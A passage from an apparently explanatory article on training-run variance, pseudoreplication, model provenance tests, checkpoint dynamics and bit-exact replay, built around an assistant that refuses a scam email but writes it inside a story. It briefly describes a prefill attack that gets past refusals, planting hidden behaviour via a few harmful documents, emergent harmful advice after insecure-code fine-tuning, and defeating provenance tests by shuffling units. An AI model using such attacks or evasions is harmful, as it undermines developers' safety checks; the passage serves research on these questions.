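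Such experiments need more controls than the untouched copy. Any large enough edit disrupts a network, so a fair test includes random edits of the same size and a check that the model can still do unrelated tasks. An edit may also put the network into a state that no real prompt would produce. If an edit has no effect, other parts of the network may have made up for the change. It is also hard to know what to edit. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, another reply to Pope and Belrose, points out the huge gap between having a model's weights and understanding what goes on inside it.

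A successful edit explains more than a comparison of two matched prompts, because it identifies part of the mechanism that turns the prompt into a refusal. But like any other test on copies, it doesn't show what in training produced that mechanism.

### Recipe, run and sampling noise

All three designs have the same statistical limit. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if answer $j$ from run $i$ misbehaves and 0 if it does not. Then

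$$y_{ij} = \mu + r_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the recipe mean, the rate of misbehaviour averaged over all the runs that the recipe could produce. The run effect $r_i$ is the amount by which the rate of run $i$ lies above or below that mean. The last term, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, is sampling noise, the difference between a single answer and the rate of the model that gave it. If an experimenter averages $n$ answers from copies of run $i$, the result is

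$$\bar y_i = \mu + r_i + \bar\varepsilon_i$$

Collecting more answers shrinks only $\bar\varepsilon_i$. The average converges to $\mu + r_i$, and we can't separate $\mu$ from $r_i$ using the answers alone. The same is true of the effect of adding a sentence or editing an activation, because that effect also has a mean over training runs and a deviation for each run.

The uncertainty about the recipe therefore has two parts as well:

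$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y_i) = \sigma_r^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between runs and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the average variance of single answers within a run. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) divides the variance of a test score in the same way, into the variation under one fixed trained model and the variation across training runs. An error bar calculated from copies contains only the second term of the formula.

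The phrase "run-to-run variance" can obscure whether a model was retrained or only retested. *Jais 3* (2026), which documents a family of Arabic-centred models, reports under that heading that almost 90% of the results vary by less than one point between runs. Each run is a new set of answers from the same finished model, so the figure does not include any differences that retraining would cause. Retraining can account for the larger part of the variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the error bar from a test of 1,000 items was ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

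No statistical method can estimate $\sigma_r^2$ from one run. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for test questions. If all the questions of one type come from a single source, we can't use them to estimate how much sources differ, so the paper takes the missing variance from outside the test. A developer who can afford only one large run might similarly use an estimate from several runs of a cheaper model, but would have to assume that both models vary about equally from run to run.

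### A recipe that goes wrong one time in ten

Imagine a recipe for which nine runs in ten produce an assistant that misbehaves 2% of the time, while one run in ten produces an assistant that misbehaves 40% of the time. The recipe mean is

$$\mu = 0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 5.8\%$$

The run effect is −3.8 points for a typical run and +34.2 points for a bad one, so no run misbehaves at the average rate of 5.8%.

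A developer who trains once will probably get a typical run. If 10,000 answers from copies of that model give a rate of 2%, the standard error is 0.14 points and the 95% interval is about 1.7 to 2.3%. This is an excellent estimate for that assistant, but it is wrong by a factor of almost three for the recipe. The interval doesn't reflect this error because it leaves out the variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of 11.4 points, about 80 times the standard error.

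More runs raise the chance of seeing at least one bad run, which is $1 - 0.9^R$ for $R$ runs, and give a more precise estimate of the recipe mean.

| Independent runs | Chance of at least one bad run | Standard error of the recipe mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.4 points |
| 5 | 41% | 5.1 points |
| 10 | 65% | 3.6 points |
| 22 | 90% | 2.4 points |
| 44 | 99% | 1.7 points |

The last column assumes enough answers per run to make sampling noise negligible. Few are needed, since an assistant that misbehaves 40% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting through ten answers without misbehaving. For learning about the recipe, 22 runs with 100 answers each are therefore far better than one run with 10,000 answers, although the answers cost almost nothing and the runs may cost millions of dollars. Even with ten runs, there is a 35% chance of missing the problem.

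### Counting answers as if they were models

Statisticians call the developer's mistake pseudoreplication. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert introduced the term in 1984 for experiments in which researchers treat repeated measurements as independent cases. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, explain it with mouse brains. To test whether male mice have heavier brains than females, a researcher could weigh the brains of one male and one female five times each, or weigh the brains of five males and five females once. Both designs give ten numbers, but the first includes only one animal of each sex, and weighing their brains repeatedly only makes those two weights more accurate.

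The mistake is common even where the rules are clear. Lazic and colleagues examined 200 published studies in which researchers treated parent animals and measured effects on the offspring. The sample size in such studies should be the number of litters or parents, yet 46% had pseudoreplication, only 22% clearly had valid replication, and the rest gave too little information to tell. A better analysis afterwards cannot fix a study with pseudoreplication, because the study lacks the independent cases it needs.

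Lazic and colleagues distinguish the biological unit, which the conclusion is about; the experimental unit, which the researcher independently assigns to one treatment or another; and the observational unit, which the researcher measures. Only experimental units add to the sample size. In a test of whether removing crime novels from the corpus makes assistants refuse more, the treatment applies to whole training runs, so each run is an experimental unit and each answer is an observational unit. An experiment with one run per condition therefore has a sample size of one per condition, however many answers the researcher collects.

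*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) used one training run per condition because of limited computing resources. It acknowledges that this rules out formal statistical inference and that firm conclusions would take at least five seeds. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes a more typical case, in which a researcher collects 1,000 answers from one model and analyses them as 1,000 independent participants.

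Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap, which recalculates a result many times after randomly redrawing the pretraining seeds, the seeds of any later training and the test examples. The spread of the recalculated results reflects chance variation from all three, but the method needs several separately trained models.

### Judging one deployed model

A company deciding whether to release an assistant, or a hospital deciding whether to use it, needs to know how that assistant behaves rather than the recipe mean, because every user will talk to copies of the same weights. If the assistant misbehaves 2% of the time, its users should expect 2%, even if the recipe mean is 5.8%. If it is the bad run, ten or twenty answers will probably reveal that, and good results from reruns would not change how it behaves.

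Statistical work on pseudoreplication supports this view. Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, criticises parts of Lazic and colleagues' framework but agrees with them that repeated measurements on one mouse are legitimate replicates for studying that mouse, and become pseudoreplicates when the researcher draws conclusions about mice in general. He writes that "whether a study is pseudoreplicated depends on its scope." In the experiment with the short-story sentence, the researcher assigns the sentence to separate conversations with one model. These conversations are valid experimental units for a conclusion about that model, and for this purpose 1,000 of them are better than ten, as long as they cover enough different wordings.

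A safety test on copies can be complete without retraining if the prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. That condition is hard to meet, especially if Marks and Samin are right about more capable systems, but training more models would not make it easier.

The conclusion stops applying when the weights change. A developer who claims that a training method makes assistants safer, or assumes that the next version will behave like the current one, is making a claim about the training recipe. In the example, a new run of the same recipe has a one in ten chance of producing an assistant that misbehaves 40% of the time, even if the old assistant passed every test. The developer would have to test the new weights from the beginning.

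## What finished weights and saved checkpoints record about training

Finished weights contain traces of the training run that produced them. Different runs could in principle end with the same weights, but a large model has billions of them, and two runs with different seeds almost never match. Researchers can now detect some of these traces, which concern a model's ancestry and its data. The traces they can detect don't explain why an assistant refuses to write a scam email but will write the same email as a prop for a story.

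### Testing whether two models share an ancestor

Developers often build a new model by fine-tuning a finished one, that is, training it further on new data. The company that made the original may want to know whether a rival's model is a fine-tuned version of its own. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) frame this as a statistical test of whether the two models started from independent random weights. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds count as independent, even though they share all their data. A model trained to imitate another model's outputs also counts as independent of it.

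The method relies on a symmetry in the network. Each layer of a typical language model contains a block of hidden units that computes

$$f(x) = D\,(\sigma(Gx) \odot (Ux))$$

where $G$ and $U$ have one row of weights for each hidden unit, $D$ has one column for each, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. If we shuffle the rows of $G$ and $U$ and the columns of $D$ in the same way, the units change places but the output stays the same. Random starting weights favour no particular order of the units, and the usual optimisers treat every unit alike. The shuffled network is therefore exactly what the same training would have produced from shuffled starting weights, and it was as likely to come out as the original. This amounts to a large supply of alternative training outcomes without any training, though they all behave identically.

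To test whether models A and B are related, the researcher measures how close their weights are, then repeats the measurement after each of 99 random shuffles of A's hidden units. If B is a fine-tuned version of A, the fifth unit of B still resembles the fifth unit of A, and shuffling destroys the match. If the models are unrelated, shuffling makes no systematic difference. When the unshuffled A is closer to B than all 99 shuffled versions, the p-value (the probability of such a result if the models were independent) is 0.01.

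A faster version pairs each unit of A with the most similar unit of B and checks whether the pairs come out in the original order. Combining this check over all 32 layers can give far smaller p-values. Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related according to public documentation, and the tests detected all 69. For the related pairs that they report in detail, the faster version gave p-values below $10^{-307}$, near the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. Comparing Llama 2 with four unrelated models gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.98.

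The trace survives extensive further training. Llemma, a mathematical model descended from Llama 2, was trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 37.5% of the amount used to train Llama 2, and the tests still linked it to Llama 2. Comparing the models' behaviour would have been less reliable. CodeLlama also descends from Llama 2, but its next-word predictions differ from Llama 2's more than those of two independently trained models differ from each other.

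An opponent can defeat these tests by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change the model's behavior. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a test that pairs the units twice, once by their responses to $G$ and once by their responses to $U$, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling doesn't defeat this test because it changes both pairings in the same way. The test lacks the earlier ones' mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its output behaved like a valid p-value. It also showed which layers Meta kept when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to Llama 3.2 3B.

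None of the tests can distinguish a parent and its fine-tuned child from two children of one parent. They also don't detect what runs of the same recipe share across seeds. As a check, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same corpus with different starting weights and data orders, and the tests found no relationship at any of four points in training. A researcher could therefore use the tests to show that our assistant descends from a certain base model, which narrows down where the odd line might have come from, but the tests could not show whether the base model already had it.

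The related pairs in this study shared a pretrained model, not just starting weights. Starting weights may also leave lasting traces. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that an untrained network already favours certain tokens, that the seed determines which ones, and that the pattern remains detectable throughout training.

### Traces of the order of the data

Language models predict a passage slightly better if they saw it recently. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to test whether a suspect model comes from a particular training run. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which newer writing covers older writing that someone has scraped off.)

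The developer needs a log of which passage appeared when. From it they draw a random sample of passages and obtain the probability that the suspect model assigns to each. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the developer divides by the probability from a reference model known to be unrelated. The test statistic is the rank correlation

$$\rho\left(\log\frac{\mu(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)},\; t_i\right)$$

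where $x_i$ is a passage, $t_i$ its position in the log, $\mu$ the suspect model and $\mu_0$ the reference. If the suspect model comes from this run, later passages should have relatively higher probabilities. If it does not, the correlation should be near zero, because the developer shuffled the data at random and any other order was equally likely. That random shuffle makes the p-value exact whatever the data contain.

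The correlations are only between 0.001 and 0.1, but they can be detected with enough passages. For an unrelated model, the correlation typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ passages, which is 0.001 for a million passages, so a correlation of 0.01 would be ten standard errors from zero. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. In the three weakest cases, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

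The method also exposed an error in the documentation for a widely used Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. According to the documentation, the developers trained the model on a corpus with duplicate documents removed. But the test on the finished weights gave a p-value of $10^{-60}$ for the order of the corpus that still contains the duplicates, which indicates that they used that corpus instead.

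The developer needs the training log to run the test, so the test can confirm the order of the examples but not reconstruct it. Suppose the assistant's developer suspects that a few borderline examples near the end of post-training led the assistant to treat the plain request and the story differently. The log already shows that those examples came late. The test could confirm that the assistant came from this run, but not that those examples changed what it refuses, because a passage can become slightly easier for the model to predict without affecting its refusals.

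The trace is also far too faint to identify single documents. Biderman and colleagues review attempts to tell whether a given passage was in Pythia's corpus, and these barely beat guessing. They attribute this partly to the size of the corpus and the models having seen most of it only about once. Models seem to memorise text word for word only after considerable repetition, and some apparent exceptions turn out to be standard templates that a model can complete without having seen that copy. A crime novel would probably leave nothing anyone could find in the weights unless it appeared in the corpus many times.

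### Fingerprints in generated text

Models also differ in their ordinary writing, even when they learned from the same data. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) had each of several models continue the first 50 characters of a million web pages. They then trained two classifiers to identify which model wrote each continuation. One used only word counts, and the other was a neural network that could pick up subtler patterns. They tested both on 10,000 new texts and compared the accuracy with chance, which is one in three for three models.

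They began with six public model families, then removed the differences between them by training their own models on 100 billion tokens of one corpus.

| What differed between the models | Chance | Word counts | Neural classifier | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family, including data (six models) | 16.7% | 49.2% | 85.0% | 82% |
| Size (three models) | 33.3% | 39.0% | 55.6% | 33% |
| Learning rate, i.e. step size (three models) | 33.3% | 39.4% | 49.4% | 24% |
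| Seed (three models) | 33.3% | 44.5% | 46.1% | 19% |
| Starting weights only (three models) | 33.3% | 38.0% | 39.9% | 10% |

The last column corrects for lucky guesses. It gives the share of texts a classifier would have to recognise with certainty, guessing the rest, to match the neural classifier's accuracy. With three seeds, that share is about one in five.

The neural classifier did little better than the one that counted words, so models trained from different seeds differ mostly in how often they use particular words. As Suzuki and colleagues extended training to a trillion tokens, models that differed only in starting weights or only in data order became steadily harder for the classifiers to tell apart. Commercial models train on far more than a trillion tokens, so differences between seeds may be very faint in them. Fine-tuning can add new differences. Three copies of one small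 model, fine-tuned on the same instructions in different orders, could be told apart with 40.3% accuracy.

These classifiers recover less history than the tests on weights do. They need labelled text from every candidate model, and they identify only which candidate wrote a passage. The results show that a run effect on behaviour exists, at least in small models. They don't measure its size for refusals, because two models could use words in nearly the same proportions and still differ in which requests for scam emails they refuse.

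Differences in training data leave stronger marks. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on several pretraining corpora could identify which corpus a model was trained on from text the model wrote. The same approach can estimate the proportions of a mixture of corpora, so an outsider might learn roughly what kinds of text an assistant's pretraining contained. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) finds that fingerprints in text remain detectable even between lightly adapted versions of the same base model. But even a perfect inventory of the corpus would not show which part of it produced a particular line of the model's output.

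### Saved checkpoints and leftover structures

Saved checkpoints provide a much fuller record of training than the finished weights alone. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra argued for using such records in interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a network. She criticized the field's habit of examining only the finished model.

She compares this with natural history before Darwin. For centuries Europeans believed that a bird raising a cuckoo chick was a generous host, until an account of how the cuckoo's habit evolved showed that the bird was being tricked. Researchers who find an orderly pattern in a trained network similarly tend to assume that the network uses it. Saphra suggests other explanations, each with a counterpart in biology. The pattern may have had a function early in training and lost it, like the human tailbone.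 It may be a side effect of training that never had a function, or a precondition for something that developed later, as sensitivity to light had to come before the complex eye. Leftover patterns are likely because early and late training differ so much. At first a language model behaves much like a table of which words tend to follow the last one or two, and it learns longer grammatical patterns only later.

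Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond to only one kind of object. These neurons looked like an ideal starting point for explaining a network. One group of researchers then found that they can harm performance, and a later group traced them to an early phase of training, after which they remained as a vestige. A researcher looking only at the finished network would have seen neurons with clear meanings and had no reason to suspect that they were unimportant.

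Suppose someone finds a group of neurons in our assistant that respond strongly to fiction. They might cause it to grant the request for the story, or they might be left over from pretraining on novels and have no effect on refusals. Editing their activations in a copy would show whether they affect refusals now. Checkpoints would show when they appeared and whether they once did something else.

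In Saphra's own research, checkpoints helped rule out an explanation. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the results fell into clusters, which handled unfamiliar text differently. They suspected that each run had become trapped in its own region, but they could not tell from the finished classifiers whether one cluster contained slower runs that would eventually join the other. The checkpoints showed that runs well inside either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others crossed over to the better one.

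Saphra accepts that some questions can be answered without checkpoints. The finished model alone is enough to establish that a neuron responds to a certain feature, just as people knew that eyes are for seeing long before they knew about evolution. She also accepts that observing training isn't enough for causal claims, which require interventions.

### Changes within a single run

Recent checkpoint studies have found that training is less orderly than the usual measurements suggest. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, a May 2026 blog post by Wen, Wu and colleagues, tested checkpoints from OLMo 3 and Apertus, two model families with public training data. In one test, the prompt lists subtractions and additions whose correct answers are 1, 2 and 3, then asks for 68 − 60. A model answers 4 if it continues the sequence and 8 if it does the arithmetic.

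The 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 model got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, none right at 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% right at 2.21 trillion. Someone with only the first and last of those checkpoints would have seen almost no change. The models' scores swung similarly on other tests, such as telling true statements from ones that merely sound true, but rose smoothly on ordinary benchmarks.

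Wen and colleagues tested whether the swings were artefacts. The swings appeared in the models' probabilities as well as in the percentage of correct answers, so a harsh scoring rule did not cause them. Training a checkpoint for one more step hardly changed its behaviour, even with a very large step size. Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that a network has limited capacity, so shallow circuits that it learned early compete with more general ones, and recent data determine which prevail. These tests measure behaviour, so the competing circuits are an inference. The developers had shuffled the pretraining data, so if recent data do cause the swings, the differences between one stretch of data and the next are mostly due to chance.

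In support, Wen and colleagues continued training from one checkpoint on different selections of data. The behaviour kept swinging with a random selection, but settled as intended with two selections meant to push it in opposite directions. They describe this as a small preliminary experiment, and it covers one test and one starting checkpoint. It also relies on new training runs from the checkpoint, so it goes beyond reading what the original run recorded.

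The swings may matter for safety training. Wen and colleagues gave the same post-training to checkpoints from 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, chosen because the first did well on their tests and the second did badly. The earlier checkpoint became much more resistant to an attack in which the user writes the first words of the assistant's answer to get past a refusal. It also did better than the checkpoint from the end of pretraining. An assistant's refusals may therefore depend partly on when the developer happened to stop pretraining, which the post-training data does not record.

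Other researchers look for changes inside the network. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a tiny model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, the components through which a network draws on earlier words. For each token in a sample of text, they estimated how small changes to each head's weights would affect the prediction of that token compared with predictions in general. The resulting 16 numbers for each token show which heads help to predict it and which work against it. A program then arranged the tokens on a flat map so that those with similar numbers lie close together.

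They drew this map at four points in a run of 50,000 steps. After 900 steps, different kinds of token were mixed together. By step 9,000, blank spaces had formed a separate cluster. By step 17,500, the map had thickened because tokens that complete a repeated phrase had separated from the others. This matches the development of the induction circuit, a known mechanism that continues a phrase by looking up how it continued earlier in the text. By the end, the blank spaces had formed a previously undescribed structure, the "spacing fin", in which spaces preceded by more spaces lay further out, as if the model were counting them.

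Wang and colleagues do not yet know how the counting works. How their software splits text into tokens may also have made spaces unusually important. A flat map can distort distances, so they rely only on its large features. Three more runs with other seeds gave similar maps, although different heads were responsible. Nobody has shown that the method is useful for models of commercial size.

### A sequence without a cause

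In that run, the blank spaces separated before the repeated phrases did. The four maps can't show whether the first development made the second possible or whether the two structures are unrelated and the repeated phrases take longer to learn.

The difficulty is the same for any single run. Each update depends on both the current weights and the next batch, but a run contains only one batch for each set of weights. The step size, the amount of data seen and the structures already in place also change together during training. If the assistant's line appears between two checkpoints in post-training, the examples between them may have created it, or they may have brought out something that pretraining had prepared, in which case almost any examples might have done the same.

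Saved checkpoints can still rule out some explanations, since a cause must come before its effect. If the base model already treated the two requests differently, post-training did not create the difference, though it may have preserved or strengthened it. This is hard to check because a base model continues text instead of answering requests, so the experimenter needs a comparable measure, such as how likely the model is to complete each kind of email.

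Finding no sign of a tendency in the base model is weaker evidence. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a series of pretraining checkpoints on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The size of this effect varied between checkpoints. Pretraining can therefore make a model prone to acquiring a tendency it does not yet show, and prompting the checkpoints would not necessarily reveal this.

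A record of one run can be useful for prediction even if it doesn't identify causes. Biderman and colleagues report that partly trained versions of a large model are better than smaller finished models at predicting which passages the finished large model will memorise. They want researchers to explain the training process as well, because such an explanation would apply to every model the process produces. They acknowledge the objection that developers must reduce harm now, without waiting for a theory, and reply that the two kinds of work can proceed together.

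Saved checkpoints can show that one change followed another during training, but not whether the first caused the second. Biderman and colleagues cite a study of language models, which suddenly develop an internal representation of sentence structure and soon afterwards improve at grammar. The researchers altered when the representation developed and found that it brought about the improvement. The original checkpoints could not have shown this, however closely spaced, because in that run the representation developed at only one time.

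## Replaying a training run and branching it partway

Suppose the developer of our assistant has one checkpoint from before the odd line appeared and another from a thousand steps later, when the assistant already refuses the scam email but grants the short-story version. The developer can rerun training from the first checkpoint with the same recipe, seed and software, saving the weights after every step to find where the line appeared. But the line would appear at the same step every time, so the developer would have to change something to learn whether the run could have gone differently.

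### What a perfect replay adds

A perfect replay produces the same final weights, bit for bit, so it only makes another copy of the network. Even a hundred perfect replays would not measure the variance between runs.

A replay lets the developer examine states that nobody saved. One snapshot of a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 100,000 of them would fill 6.4 petabytes. The developer can instead keep a few checkpoints and regenerate the states between them as needed. Wen and colleagues saw OLMo 3's scores suddenly fall and recover, and a replay could show whether the fall took ten steps or a thousand.

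Replays also let outsiders check a developer's account of how a model was trained. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained so that anyone can repeat any single step and compare the result with the published one. An approximate check could miss a few harmful documents, which may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

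### Why a rerun drifts away from the original

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format can only represent every eighth whole number at that size. Starting from 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

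Training a network consists largely of long sums, which chips split among thousands of parallel threads. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists several things that can change the order of addition. Some routines add each thread's result as it arrives. The number of chips determines where a sum splits. Some software also times several routines for the same operation to choose one, so two runs may use different routines.

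These differences are tiny, but they grow. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, varying that source and fixing the others. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points with new starting weights, 0.25 with a new data order and 0.22 when only the hardware's rounding varied. In every group, two models typically disagreed on 10.5 to 10.7% of the test images.

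Summers and Dinneen also tried the smallest possible change to the starting point. They moved one weight in the first layer to the next number that the 32-bit format can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The accuracy of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, both were close to 90% accurate again. But when they repeated the experiment with many different weights, the results varied about as much as with any other source of randomness.

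The effects of these sources do not add up, either. If starting weights, data order, random alterations to the images and hardware rounding had contributed independently, varying all of them would have given a standard deviation of about 0.47 points. Summers and Dinneen measured 0.26. One source is apparently enough to produce nearly all the variation this recipe allows, which makes it hard to divide the variation among them. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, found a standard deviation of 0.02 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different seeds, and concluded that hardware was the main source. They might have concluded the same about seeds if they had fixed the hardware and varied only the seeds.

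Training runs with similar overall accuracy can also differ greatly on particular kinds of input. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) summarises two older studies. Pham and colleagues (2020) found that differences in implementation alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% between identical training runs, but changed accuracy on a single class of images by up to 52.4%. Zhuang and colleagues (2021) also found a much larger effect on single classes and subgroups than on overall accuracy. An imperfect replay of our assistant might therefore refuse as often overall as the original and still treat the short-story request differently.

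### Bit-exact training in 2026

In 2021, Summers and Dinneen could switch off the hardware noise on one type of chip, though this reduced speed by about 15%. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that such settings do not carry over between chip types, and that models trained on two generations of Nvidia chip can have similar accuracy but very different predictions. Donaghy and colleagues reserve the word "determinism" for getting the same result again on the same machine, and use "reproducibility" for getting it on other hardware too.

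Determinism now seems fairly common among large developers. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, but reports that it can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built deterministic routines for pretraining, post-training and everyday use of the model, with minimal loss of speed. Covering all three matters because in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training examples, so a replay that samples even one different word soon has different data.

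Making a run reproducible across different hardware takes more work and more computing time. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum on every type of chip. They also defined the data as a single stream that does not depend on the number of machines, and made each random number a function of the seed and its position. Rhyner and colleagues report that training reproducibly across hardware takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training. Replaying the whole run on one machine is impractical, so Gensyn published a checkpoint every 100 steps and hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps.

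Rhyner and colleagues make the order of addition irrelevant instead. They work with 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that a 32-bit running total can usually hold a sum of their products without rounding. In their tests, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results needed no rounding. Their software quickly checks whether each result is certain to be exact and recomputes the rest with slower, exact arithmetic. Over 200 steps of training, a model with 8 billion weights had identical states on AMD and Nvidia chips. The method added 12 to 60% to the time per step for the larger inputs. Two hundred steps is a very short run, so a rare fault might not have appeared.

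Exact arithmetic removes accidental changes, but training is still sensitive to deliberate changes. If the developer replays the run without one crime novel, the difference can grow as a rounding error does. A change in the odd line might then have little to do with the novel's contents, because removing a cookbook could have had the same effect.

### Copying a network partway and changing one copy

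Branching can measure this sensitivity at different points in training. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues and a group led by Stanislav Fort each trained a parent network partway, made two copies, and continued training them with different noise, such as different data orders. Copies made early ended up in different places, but copies made after an initial unstable period ended up close together, as measured by the loss barrier, defined below.

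In these experiments the noise differed at every step after the split. Two copies that end up far apart might have separated immediately, or drifted apart gradually under many small disturbances. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, changed the design so that the copies differ only at the moment of the split:

1. Choose the starting weights of a network.
2. Train it to step $t$.
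3. Make two copies and add a small random change of a chosen size to the weights of one.
4. Train both copies to the end with exactly the same batches in the same order, on deterministic software.
5. Measure how far apart the finished networks are.

Any difference at the end then comes from the one change at step $t$. Kwok and colleagues repeated the procedure for many values of $t$ and many sizes of change. Some changes imitated an extra training step on a random batch, and others went in a random direction.

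Distance between the weights is a poor measure for the last step, because networks can move apart in weights without ending up in separate solutions. Kwok and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the loss barrier, which Frankle and colleagues had used. Loss is the error that training tries to reduce. If $W_T$ and $W'_T$ are the finished weights of the two copies and $\ell$ is the loss on the training data, the barrier is

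$$B = \sup_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha W_T + (1-\alpha)W'_T\big) - \alpha\,\ell(W_T) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(W'_T)\Big]$$

For each $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the first term is the loss of a network whose weights are a blend of the two, with $\alpha = 0.5$ giving the plain average. The other terms subtract the loss expected if it changed evenly from one network to the other, and the supremum is the largest gap. Suppose both copies have a loss of 0.1 and their average has a loss of 1.5, the highest on the path. The barrier is then 1.4, and the copies have settled in separate low-loss regions, or basins. A barrier near zero suggests that they share a basin, in which case averaging them gives a working network.

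### How quickly the sensitivity fades

Kwok and colleagues first used a small image classifier. Changing the weights at the start of training by 0.01% of their size led to a large barrier at the end, and so did changing a single weight. The same changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only changes as large as 10% of the starting weights produced any barrier.

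A barrier might be harmless if the copies had learned the same function with their hidden units in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tested this by reordering one copy's units to match the other's as closely as possible, and the barriers did not shrink. A better method might find a match that theirs missed, but they think this unlikely because the same method reduces barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights.

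The training recipe also affects the sensitivity. Raising the step size more gradually at the start, using larger batches, and making the network wider and shallower all made training more stable. The Adam optimiser, a common choice for language models, made it less stable. No combination tested removed the barriers for changes at the very start.

Summers and Dinneen had found a much slower decline. When they trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and only then let the noise vary, the models' final accuracy varied nearly as much as when the noise varied from the start. The two results are compatible because Summers and Dinneen let the noise continue until the end and measured the spread in accuracy, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one change and measured barriers. Networks in the same basin can still give different answers to individual questions. The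 slower decline is probably the better guide for an odd line in an assistant's refusals.

A trained network can be sensitive to its starting weights without preserving every property of them. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from starting weights of different overall scale. With plain gradient descent and small steps, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest scale to 58.6% for the largest, although all the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. With Adam the gap was only 4.3 points, and a standard, well-tuned recipe for plain gradient descent removed the gap. A recipe can evidently erase the effect of the starting weights' scale while still sending two nearly identical starts to different basins.

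### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Post-training starts from a network that has already been trained for a long time, so it might be past the sensitive period. Kwok and colleagues found that this is often true for image models. Fine-tuning a pretrained classifier on a new set of images was generally more stable than training from random weights, and more stable still after longer pretraining.

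Language models did not follow this pattern. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the MultiBERTs of Sellam and colleagues from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the longest-trained checkpoint gave the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also sometimes made fine-tuning OLMo models on school mathematics problems less stable. Kwok and colleagues suspect that heavy pretraining can make a model brittle, but they did not test this. Changes made early in fine-tuning mattered more than later ones, so post-training may have its own sensitive early period.

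### Branches that differ in the last stretch of pretraining

A researcher can also give each branch different data instead of different random noise. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took a checkpoint of a small OLMo model after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining and made six branches. They trained each on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier total. The first four branches were trained on ordinary web text, more strictly filtered web text, mathematics and synthetic textbooks, respectively. The fifth was trained on discussions of values and of how AI should behave, and the sixth on safety text, in which harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers come with critiques and revisions.

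All branches then went through the same two stages of post-training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 example conversations, some of which teach refusal. After it, the branches were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The second was preference training, which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. It rewarded helpfulness and not safety, so the models refused less often as a side effect.

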